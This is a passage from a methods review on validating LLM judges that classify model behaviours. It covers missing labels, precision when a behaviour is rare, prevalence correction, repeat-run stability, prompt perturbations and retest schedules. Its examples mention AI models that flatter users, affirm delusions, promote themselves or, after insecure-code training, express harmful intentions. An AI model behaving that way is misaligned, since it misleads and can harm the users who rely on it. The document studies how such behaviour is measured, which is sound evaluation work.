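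Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. The models' answers on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the automated judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Someone who used the judges to validate the questionnaire would have concluded that it worked. The difference is suggestive at best, since it comes from one of five traits and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

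### Missing answers

LLM judges sometimes decline to answer, say that they can't tell, or return text that can't be parsed. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers rarely state how such cases were handled.

The way "cannot assess" labels are handled affects both accuracy and kappa. In one example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a person and a judge each label 100 items as "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". Dropping every item that either of them labelled "cannot assess" leaves 70 items, with an accuracy of 71% and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as "unmet" gives an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0.39, and keeping it as a third label gives 60% and 0.37. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items that received a usable label, along with accuracy on those items.

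A classifier's missing judgements are rarely random. In SciIntBench, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no readable judgement for 979 of the 21,600 responses, with a failure rate of 2.8% for overt requests and 7.0% for the most covert ones. In the human-rated sample, Claude agreed with the majority of raters on 91.5% of the 973 responses it judged, and GPT-5.5 did so on 90.8% of all 997 responses. Counting Claude's missing judgements as errors lowers its agreement to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.

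The problem is more serious if a judge tends to return no label for the behaviour it is supposed to detect, for example because it refuses to process disturbing text. Suppose the invented detector returns no label for 30 of the 200 replies that affirm a delusion and flags 153 of the other 170. Its sensitivity is 90% on the replies it labels but only 77% on all 200. The validation should treat a missing label the way the live system will, so if that system lets unlabelled replies through, every true case among them counts as a miss.

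### Precision when the behaviour is rare

Many teams validate on a sample in which about half the items show the behaviour, because this gives them plenty of true cases. With 500 replies that affirm a delusion and 500 that don't, the invented detector would produce 450 true flags and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95% and a kappa of 0.85. On a platform where 2% of replies affirm a delusion, the same detector has a precision of 27% and a kappa of 0.40.

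The formula for precision shows why. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π,

precision = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)).

The detector would need a specificity of 99.8% to reach 90% precision at 2% prevalence with the same sensitivity. Showing that it is this specific takes thousands of replies without the behaviour, and a balanced sample of 1,000 contains only 500.

A precision measured on a balanced sample therefore doesn't apply to a live platform until the team recalculates it. Even the recalculated figure may be too high, because people who assemble balanced samples tend to choose clear examples of both kinds, while live traffic contains fiction, jokes and ambiguous sympathy. If the detector's specificity on live replies were 90% instead of 95%, its precision would be 16%.

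### Correcting the measured rate

A classifier with low precision can still give a good estimate of prevalence if its error rates are known. The share of items it flags, q, consists of true flags and false alarms:

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The invented detector flags 6.7% of replies, so the estimate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 2%, which is the true figure. Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The result is negative if the share of items the classifier flags is lower than its false-alarm rate. The team should then set the estimate to zero and check whether the specificity applies to the new data.

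The correction also matters for comparing models. If 2% of one model's replies affirm a delusion and 4% of another's do, the detector flags 6.7% and 8.4%. The second model affirms delusions twice as often, but its flagged rate is only about a quarter higher. Using the same classifier on both models doesn't remove this distortion.

For a rare behaviour, the corrected estimate depends heavily on specificity. These are the results for the same flagged rate of 6.7% with slightly different error rates:

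| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.8% |

When a behaviour is rare, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimated prevalence far more than a ten-point error in sensitivity. A team estimating the prevalence of such a behaviour should therefore put much of its effort into labelling items that don't show it.

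### Carrying the uncertainty through

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and an honest interval for prevalence has to include their uncertainty. If n₁ validation items show the behaviour, n₀ do not, and the classifier then labels N new items, the approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

[q(1 − q)/N + π² Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose the team measured the detector's error rates on 200 replies that affirm a delusion and 200 that don't, then ran it on 10,000 new replies. The estimated share of new replies that affirm a delusion would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its 95% interval would run from below zero to 5.5%. If the team instead measured the error rates on 2,500 random replies, about 50 of which affirm a delusion, the interval would run from 0.8% to 3.2%. Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates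 would give an interval of 1.4% to 2.6% in both cases.

The human labels on the 2,500 random replies can also be used to estimate prevalence without the classifier. If the replies come from the same platform and 50 of them affirm a delusion, the estimate is 2%, plus or minus 0.55 percentage points. This is more precise than correcting the classifier's rate on 10,000 other replies. The correction is more useful when the validation items are not a random sample of the platform's traffic, but it then relies on the classifier having the same error rates on those items as on the traffic.

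Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. It takes the classifier's average on a large unlabelled set and adds the average difference between human and classifier labels on a smaller random sample from the same stream:

estimate = average classifier label on N items + average (human label − classifier label) on n items.

For the invented detector, this is 6.7% + (2.0% − 6.7%) = 2.0%. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, because the second term removes its bias. A poor classifier only makes the interval wider. Rao and Callison-Burch write that ARES, a tool for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, uses this method for its confidence intervals.

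In this basic form, with 2,500 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled replies, the method would give an interval of plus or minus 1.0 point. That is wider than the plus or minus 0.55 points from the human labels alone, because the classifier's many false alarms add more noise than its true flags remove. A refined version multiplies the classifier's labels in both terms by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, here about 0.2, and narrows the interval to plus or minus 0.50 points. This small gain is equivalent to having about a fifth more human labels.

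The gain is much larger for common behaviours. If half of all replies showed the behaviour and the team had 500 human labels, the interval would shrink from ±4.4 percentage points to ±2.4, as if the team had labelled three times as many replies. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of human labels from the platform in question, so a study can't use it if its only human labels come from another platform.

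### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the largest of these comparisons, Norman and colleagues had 21 models from nine providers choose between paired replies and collected about 541,000 judgements. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the models' written reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before choosing.

| Benchmark | Items | Basis of the reference label | Lowest and highest kappa |
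|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts' preference, with ties allowed | 0.376 and 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness | 0.271 and 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | A reply already marked as better | 0.616 and 0.898 |

Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

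Some of this movement is noise. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 2,391 items each MT-Bench kappa is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, and neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, so the order in the middle of that table is largely chance. The differences on JudgeBench, where Llama's kappa was 0.283 and MiniMax's was 0.715, are too large to be noise. Two judges that predict preferences about equally well can differ greatly at recognising correct answers, so a good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will classify a particular behaviour accurately.

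#### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues claim that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). But with chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71, and so one label would have to be far more common than the others.

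The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper's agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie, while its kappa appears to include them. Suppose a judge never answers "tie", the raters called 19% of comparisons ties, and the judge matches the raters on 85% of the rest. It then agrees with the raters on 69% of all comparisons, chance agreement is 41%, and kappa is 0.48.

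RewardBench, which has no ties, supports this explanation. With two balanced labels, kappa should be twice the raw agreement, minus 1, and the published kappas are within 0.05 of that for every judge. Most of the gap on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from ties rather than chance agreement. Although raw agreement overstates how well a judge discriminates, as the authors say, 85% agreement doesn't always correspond to a kappa of 0.48.

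#### Consistent judges with a favourite position

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.98 on MT-Bench but still favoured replies by their position. Qwen's preference for one position helped to make it so consistent. Gemini had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the replies changed Gemini's verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs, and Qwen's on 19% and 37%.

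Gemini and Qwen had unremarkable kappas on MT-Bench (0.437 and 0.406), so comparing them with human labels on that benchmark would not have exposed the problem. The researchers recommend swapping the order of the replies to check for position bias, reporting a chance-corrected statistic, repeating the run at least three times and using at least two contrasting benchmarks. A judge that labels one transcript at a time has no pair of replies to swap, but a team can make a similar check by reversing the order of the answer options in the judge's prompt.

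Length was less of a problem, since the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the replies was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This result comes from one prompt for choosing between replies, and it is compatible with Contreras's finding that judges confused verbosity with length when they had to score verbosity directly.

### What developers publish

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that invents scenarios to elicit a chosen behaviour, runs them on a target model and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. The tool's main metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. To validate the judge, the researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human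 scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75).

With only forty transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation is wide, at roughly 0.75 to 0.92. There were only three or four transcripts per behaviour, far too few to show whether the judge is worse at some behaviours than others. The researchers picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. They labelled the transcripts after finalising the judge's prompt, which is good practice, but they had refined that prompt by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They say this probably helped those two models rank highest.

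A rank correlation doesn't give the error rates at a cutoff of 7. Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), which is closer to what a user of the tool needs. Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. The researchers found no common cause for the few large disagreements, although some involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

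The researchers also tested the whole tool, Bloom, on models with known behaviour. For each of ten quirks, such as flattery, they compared a model given hidden instructions to show the quirk with the same model without those instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on human scores, but it only shows that Bloom can detect large differences.

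Bloom's comparison of 16 models on four behaviours, including delusional sycophancy, uses Opus 4.1 as the judge. The error bars show how much the results varied over three repetitions, but they don't include the judge's bias, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts will do so in every repetition.

Anthropic also relies on a judge model for its own releases. It says that Petri, its tool for exploring a model's behaviour more broadly, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Bloom's 40 transcripts can't validate Petri's judge because it is part of a different tool. Anyone using Bloom to measure a single behaviour would learn more about its judge's errors by labelling a hundred random transcripts of their own than from the three or four in the published set.

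## Testing whether the classifier repeats itself on the same input

A comparison with reference labels usually relies on a single run of the classifier. An LLM judge may label some items differently on a second run, and a repeat test measures how often this happens.

### Running the repeat test

1. Freeze the transcripts, prompt, judge model, temperature, reasoning budget and output format.
2. Switch off stored responses. A service that returns a saved answer to a repeated request makes the judge look more stable than it is.
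3. Send every item at least three times, as separate requests.
4. Keep every label, including missing ones, and calculate the flip rate and Krippendorff's alpha across the runs.

With more than two runs, the flip rate is an average over all pairs of runs. If a of R runs flag an item, the share of pairs that disagree on it is 2a(R − a)/(R(R − 1)). For example, if two of five runs flag an item, six of the ten pairs disagree, or 60%.

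When a behaviour is rare, a classifier's flags can be unstable even if its flip rate sounds small. For yes/no labels, alpha is approximately 1 − f/(2q(1 − q)), where f is the flip rate and q is the share of items flagged. The invented detector of delusion-affirming replies flags 6.7% of all replies. If its flip rate were 5%, its alpha would be 0.60, and about 37% of the replies flagged in one run would lose their flag in the next. A detector that flagged half of all replies would have an alpha of 0.90 with the same flip rate.

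Three runs are usually enough for an overall repeatability figure. *Rating Roulette* tried up to ten and found that alpha hardly changed. More runs help when the label of a particular item matters. If all five runs return no, the 95% Wilson interval for the chance of a yes on the next run reaches 43%.

Unusable answers can distort the test. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found in a pilot that about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts were unusable because some responses hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

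### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so identical input should produce identical output. On a provider's shared servers, the output often varies anyway, for three likely reasons.

Rounding can cause an LLM judge to label the same input differently on different runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the judge's rationale then builds on that token and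 may lead to a different label.

Routing may also contribute, because many large models send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, and the other requests in a batch can influence which ones. Finally, the provider may run the same request on different generations of hardware.

The rounding effect is a basic fact of computer arithmetic, and several studies have found that hosted judges vary at temperature 0. It is still a hypothesis that rounding, routing or hardware causes the changes in verdicts. Ayyagari had access only to the judges' outputs and couldn't separate the three. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), earlier researchers found some inconsistency in GPT-4o's verdicts at temperature 0, but none in open-weight judges that they ran locally. This suggests that the servers cause the variation, but the local judges were also different models from GPT-4o.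 Whatever the cause, a repeat test is still needed when the temperature is set to 0.

### Two studies with very different results

*Rating Roulette* ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, asking which of two chatbots did better or whether they tied. Alpha across the runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. The judges were more consistent when deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, with alphas from 0.326 to 0.788. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed their consistency on that task.

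Ayyagari tested four commercial judges on Google Cloud at temperature 0, with ten runs each. On two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, they scored single answers from 1 to 10. A flip there means the lead between two models on a question changed. The MT-Bench column covers only the first question of each conversation, because the judges saw the follow-up questions without their context.

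| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

These rates are lower bounds because Ayyagari didn't turn off response caching. If the service reused stored answers more often for Haiku, that could explain part of Haiku's lead.

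Most of the instability came from a minority of comparisons on which Gemini's verdict changed repeatedly. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. In the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs gave different verdicts. If every comparison had been equally likely to flip, about 23% would have changed at least once, and nearly nine in ten of those would have changed in only one run. In fact, only 26% of the comparisons that changed had just one run that differed from the rest. Ayyagari treats the comparisons that changed repeatedly as close calls, although an ambiguous question could have the same effect.

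Individual verdicts changed much more than Gemini's rankings did. Gemini put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in every run, although two Llama models with nearly equal AlpacaEval scores swapped places in four of the ten runs. The other judges' rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

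The two studies' results still differ widely when converted to the same measure. If Qwen was unanimous on 61.3% of items over three runs, its flip rate was at least 26%, about five times Gemini's. The most obvious reason is the temperature, which *Rating Roulette* set to 0.6 instead of 0. Its judges were also smaller open-weight models, and choosing between two chatbots may have produced more near-ties than comparing a response with a fixed reference. Ayyagari's much larger number of verdicts makes the estimates more precise but wouldn't lower them.

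Temperature alone doesn't determine consistency, however. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that its judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1. A team validating a flattery detector can't use a flip rate from any of these studies, because the detector's own rate depends on the judge, the settings and the number of replies near the threshold.

### What averaging can and can't fix

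Averaging several runs reduces random variation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one run has a reliability of 0.563, the average of five has

5 × 0.563 / (1 + 4 × 0.563) = 0.87.

Each extra run adds less than the one before. Two runs would reach 0.72, three 0.79 and ten 0.93. Reaching 0.90 would take seven.

The calculation assumes that the runs are equally reliable and independent, and they aren't independent if the service returns stored responses. It is also meant for averages of numeric scores, whereas Qwen's 0.563 is an alpha for three ordered verdicts, so 0.87 is an approximation. A majority vote may gain less than an average because it ignores the size of the majority. The result also holds only for a similar mix of items, since a set with more borderline cases would have a lower reliability to begin with.

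*Rating Roulette* tested a majority vote of three runs against human labels on the summary task. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that switching off random sampling hurts accuracy, because the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs.

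A majority vote over repeated runs converges on the judge's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a judge flags a harmless reply in 70% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of being wrong, and a majority vote of five runs has an 84% chance. Voting improves overall accuracy only because the judge's most common answer is right more often than not.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gives an example of bias that averaging repeated scores doesn't remove. Llama 3 8B scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of them. Its average scores were still 23 points higher than those of nine human raters, and correlated with them at only 0.275. The human raters agreed closely with each other, so noise in their scores can't explain the difference.

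Taking the majority label from five runs requires five times as much computation as a single run, and the majority label needs its own validation. Labels tend to flip mostly on borderline items, so repeating only the items that score near the threshold can save computation, as long as the rule for choosing them is fixed in advance.

### Changes that shouldn't affect the label

A judge can be perfectly stable on identical text and still change its label when someone adds a blank line. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that tests for this. It uses a language model to produce altered versions of each response:

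- **Layout:** extra blank lines, spaces or indentation, with the same words.
- **Paraphrase:** different wording with the same meaning.
- **Length:** a longer or shorter version with the same content.
- **Reversed label:** a rewrite that should get the opposite label.

The tool also sends exact duplicates to measure random variation. The researchers tested four models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on three sets of written responses. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, mostly with yes/no labels. The table gives the share of labels that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The layout row is the mean of three tests.

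| Version of the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Lengthened | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Label reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. The comparison with exact duplicates supports this only on HarmBench, where layout changes lowered the score by about 13 points. On PERSUADE, the judges did slightly worse on the duplicates than on the reformatted essays, so formatting can't be the main cause of their errors there. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score by 26 points and layout changes by only five. With about ten items per test, a single item changes one judge's score by around ten points, so none of these differences is precise.

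The scores also combine instability with inaccuracy, because a judge that gives the same wrong label to the original and the paraphrase fails the test. A better design measures how often the judge's label changes between the original and the altered version, then subtracts how often it changes when the text is identical. If 9% of labels change after a paraphrase and 5% change on identical text, the paraphrase accounts for about four percentage points.

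The direction of the changes matters as well. If lengthening 500 replies turns 40 labels from no to yes and five from yes to no, the judge is biased towards flagging long replies. It will overstate how often the behaviour occurs in models that write longer replies.

The reversed-label test is needed because a judge that labels everything "no" would pass all the other tests. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected label to only half of the rewritten responses. Someone should read the rewrites before drawing conclusions, since the model that wrote them may have changed the original responses too much or too little.

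That problem was common with AgentHarm, a benchmark of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks. The researchers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the grading criteria, mainly because the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, which wrote them, interfered. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed five of the 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only two but wrongly flagged four of 16 transcripts edited to meet the criteria.

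#### Small edits to the judge's prompt

The judge's own prompt can be tested in the same way. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, make copies of a prompt with a few typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fit a model from educational testing to the scores:

P(score of item j ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))).

Here θ_j is the underlying quality of item j, which is the same for every copy of the prompt. Each copy p has its own sensitivity to quality, α_p, and its own cut points between scores, β_pk. The model can therefore separate the effect of the prompt from differences between items.

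For each copy, Choi and colleagues measure how much quality varies among items with the same score. They consider a judge consistent if the standard deviation of this measure across copies is less than 10% of its mean. They limit the test to minor edits because they regard a substantially reworded or reorganised prompt as a new instrument that needs its own check. For yes/no labels, the percentage of labels that change between copies is a simpler measure and probably sufficient.

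#### Answer order

Swapping the order of two answers can reveal a position bias that repeat runs miss. In a pilot with 80 questions, Ayyagari found that Haiku's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won every run. But the two models being compared differed clearly in quality, so the test could have missed a position bias that affects only near-ties.

### Deciding where more data would help

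A team that can make 5,000 judge calls could use them on new transcripts, repeat runs, other wordings of the prompt or a second judge. To choose, it needs to know how much each contributes to the variation in the results. Stanford AIMS Lab explains generalizability theory, a general method for estimating these contributions and using the estimates to plan the next study.

For yes/no labels, the split between items and runs needs only two numbers. The total variance of the labels is q(1 − q), and the part due to runs is half the flip rate. With 6.7% of replies flagged and a flip rate of 5%, the total is 0.0625, of which 0.025 comes from runs and 0.0375 from differences between items. If n items get r runs each, the flagged rate has a variance of

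(V_items + V_runs/r) / n.

When a judge labels 1,000 replies once each, the estimate of how common a behaviour is has a standard error of 0.79 percentage points. Labelling each reply five times lowers it to 0.65, but using the same 5,000 calls to label 5,000 different replies lowers it to 0.35. Labelling new replies therefore improves the estimate more than repeating runs does. Repeat runs make sense when no more replies are available, or when the team will act on individual labels.

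Ayyagari made a similar comparison by resampling the data. Gemini's ranking on Arena-Hard had nine pairs of neighbouring models. Resampling only the questions left six pairs too close to separate, resampling only the runs left three, and resampling both left six. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have needed more questions to separate all nine.

More transcripts don't help with variation between prompts or judges. With m wordings and j judges, and leaving out interactions, the variance of the average is roughly

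V_items/n + V_runs/(n × r × m × j) + V_prompts/m + V_judges/j.

Suppose the flagged rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point across reasonable wordings and three points across judges. With 5,000 replies, one wording and one judge, the total standard error is 3.2 points. Doubling the number of replies leaves it at 3.2. Adding a second judge lowers it to about 2.4, but doesn't remove errors that both judges share.

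If the team only wants to compare target models, a judge that is equally strict with all of them does little harm, but one that is harsher on some than others is a bigger problem. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them. In one case Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have been biased towards its own model, or the judges may have differed in how they scored answers cut off at the length limit.

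To estimate all these contributions, the team needs to run every combination on the same transcripts. With 100 transcripts, three wordings, two judges and two runs, that takes 1,200 calls. Without the second run, the team can't tell random noise from a judge's consistent tendency to score certain transcripts differently. Two judges give only a very rough estimate of how much judges differ in general, but it is enough to show whether the choice of judge matters more than the number of runs.

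### A check that takes about 600 calls

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a much smaller check in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They were studying whether training a model to write insecure code also makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, meaning how far they were from expressing harmful intentions or values. To test this judge, the researchers chose 100 completions from five models, with about equal numbers of low, middle and high scores.

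Haiku scored the 100 completions three more times at temperature 0. All three scores were identical for 94% of the completions, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. In another run at temperature 0.3, the scores differed by an average of 0.21 points. Balancing the sample by score probably raised the correlation. Scores at the ends of the scale may also be easier to repeat, and 39% of Haiku's scores were 0 or 10.

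GPT-4.1-mini then scored the same completions with the same prompt. Its alpha with Haiku was 0.627, and their scores differed by an average of 2.27 points. Haiku's repeated scores for a completion had an average standard deviation of 0.09, so the choice of judge affected scores far more than random variation did. The choice of judge also affected the measured gap between models trained on insecure and secure code. In this sample, their average scores differed by 1.04 points with Haiku as the judge and by 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini.

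Schreiber and Goldstein argue that Haiku's high repeatability helps to make up for its limited agreement with the other judge. But running either judge more times would not reduce the disagreement. If three people had labelled the same 100 completions, their 300 labels would have shown which judge was closer to human raters.

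## Choosing retest intervals and detecting change over time

Repeat runs made within minutes of each other measure a classifier's random variation. A retest days or months later also picks up any changes in the meantime. The right interval differs for people and models because only people can remember their first answer.

### How long people need to forget

People are usually retested after about two weeks. *We need more replication research* explains that the interval should be long enough for memory and practice effects to fade, but short enough that the respondent has not really changed. COSMIN, an initiative that sets standards for health measurements, recommends about two weeks for questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, according to *Measurement properties of Chinese-version assessment tools of self-efficacy* (2026). The figure is mostly a convention. *Prediction of depression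 in European general practice attendees* (2006) reports that expert opinion ranges from an hour to a year, depending on the task, and that 2 to 14 days is usual.

Radiology offers a closer parallel to relabelling transcripts, since radiologists often read the same images twice in one study. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 experiments in which memory could have affected the second reading, and found a median gap of 14 days between readings. It cites studies in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days. In one study, readers had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. Researchers can also make items harder to recognise. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, a pathologist waited more than 14 days between readings and saw each image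 at a different angle each time.

Two weeks is a sensible minimum between ratings of the same transcripts, and a month is safer if they contain memorable stories. The upper limit matters less than it does for patients, whose health can change between two questionnaires, because a stored transcript stays the same. But after several months, the rater's standard may have changed, so differences between the ratings can reflect drift as well as noise.

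In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then did it again months later. The segment boundaries were much the same both times, but the labels differed in every myth. The expert went through much the same sequence of labels each time, but the two sequences started one step apart. This shows that a rater can be consistent about where something happens and inconsistent about what to call it, though one person and three texts can't show how much a typical rater drifts.

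### When to retest a classifier

An LLM judge called through an API keeps no memory of earlier calls, so two runs a minute apart are as independent as two runs a month apart, provided the service isn't returning cached answers. The interval matters only because the model, its servers or the team's own software may change between runs.

Model releases are therefore a better guide to when to retest than the calendar. Some providers offer snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model with dated names. Other names are aliases that the provider can point to a new version at any time. A team using an alias needs regular checks, because the model may change without notice.

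| When to relabel the frozen transcripts | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Twice on the first day | Random variation, the baseline for every later check |
| The next day and a week later | Changes in how the provider runs the model |
| Monthly, or weekly for an alias | Updates the team didn't know about |
| Before and after any change to the model version, prompt, cutoff or software that reads the output | The effect of that change |
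| Before the provider retires a version | Nothing yet, but it is the last chance to collect the old version's labels |

Frozen transcripts are a stored set that never changes. The set should include borderline cases, and each transcript should have human reference labels. The team shouldn't use the set to tune the classifier's prompt. Because borderline labels flip most often, the set's flip rate is useful for comparing runs but not for estimating the platform's flip rate.

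Relabelling stored transcripts tests only the labelling step of the measurement. Mokkink, Boers and colleagues (2020) point out in *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* that repeating a whole procedure answers a different question from repeating one step, such as interpreting an image. If a team sends its test prompts to the target model again and labels the new replies, a different result could come from the target model or the classifier.

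### Separating the three things that can change

Suppose an LLM judge labelled 10% of a company chatbot's replies as flattery in March and 18% in September. The chatbot may have started flattering users more, or the judge may have become stricter if its provider updated it. Human raters' standards could also shift between the two dates. Target models change quickly, and a later section describes a reversal in ChatGPT-5's measured behaviour within two months.

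A crossed design separates the first two explanations. Both versions of the classifier label both sets of transcripts. In this invented case, the shares of replies flagged are:

| | March transcripts | September transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| March classifier | 10% | 14% |
| September classifier | 13% | 18% |

In the first column, both classifiers score the same text, and the updated one flags three percentage points more. In the first row, the classifier stays the same and the flagged rate rises by four points, which suggests a real change in the chatbot. The original comparison, from 10% to 18%, mixes the effect of updating the classifier with any change in the chatbot.

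The rise between March and September is four points with the old classifier and five with the new one. That one-point difference is an interaction, meaning that updating the classifier changed the results for the two sets of transcripts by different amounts. A large interaction would suggest that at least one version misclassifies the newer replies. Both sets should come from the same test prompts, or a change in what users ask will look like a change in the chatbot.

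Even the comparison across a row assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on both sets. To check this, the same raters should label a random sample from each set, mixed together and without dates. The March sample should include some transcripts they labelled at the time. If they flagged 20 of 100 then and flag 28 of the same 100 now, they are applying a looser standard, and comparing their old labels with their new ones would show an eight-point rise even though the behaviour had not changed.

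If the old classifier is no longer available in September, the team can't get the 14% in the top right, but the other three results are enough for a basic answer. Comparing the stored March labels with the new classifier's labels on the same transcripts shows the effect of the update (10% to 13%). Comparing the new classifier's results on the March and September transcripts shows the change in the chatbot (13% to 18%). Without frozen transcripts, the team can't separate the two effects.

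### Flip rates on 200 frozen transcripts

Suppose a team runs a flattery classifier on 200 frozen transcripts and stores the labels. It runs the classifier again later that day, the next day, and after the provider announces an update. Compared with the first run, 4% of labels differ on the same day, 4.5% the next day and 11% after the update (all numbers are invented).

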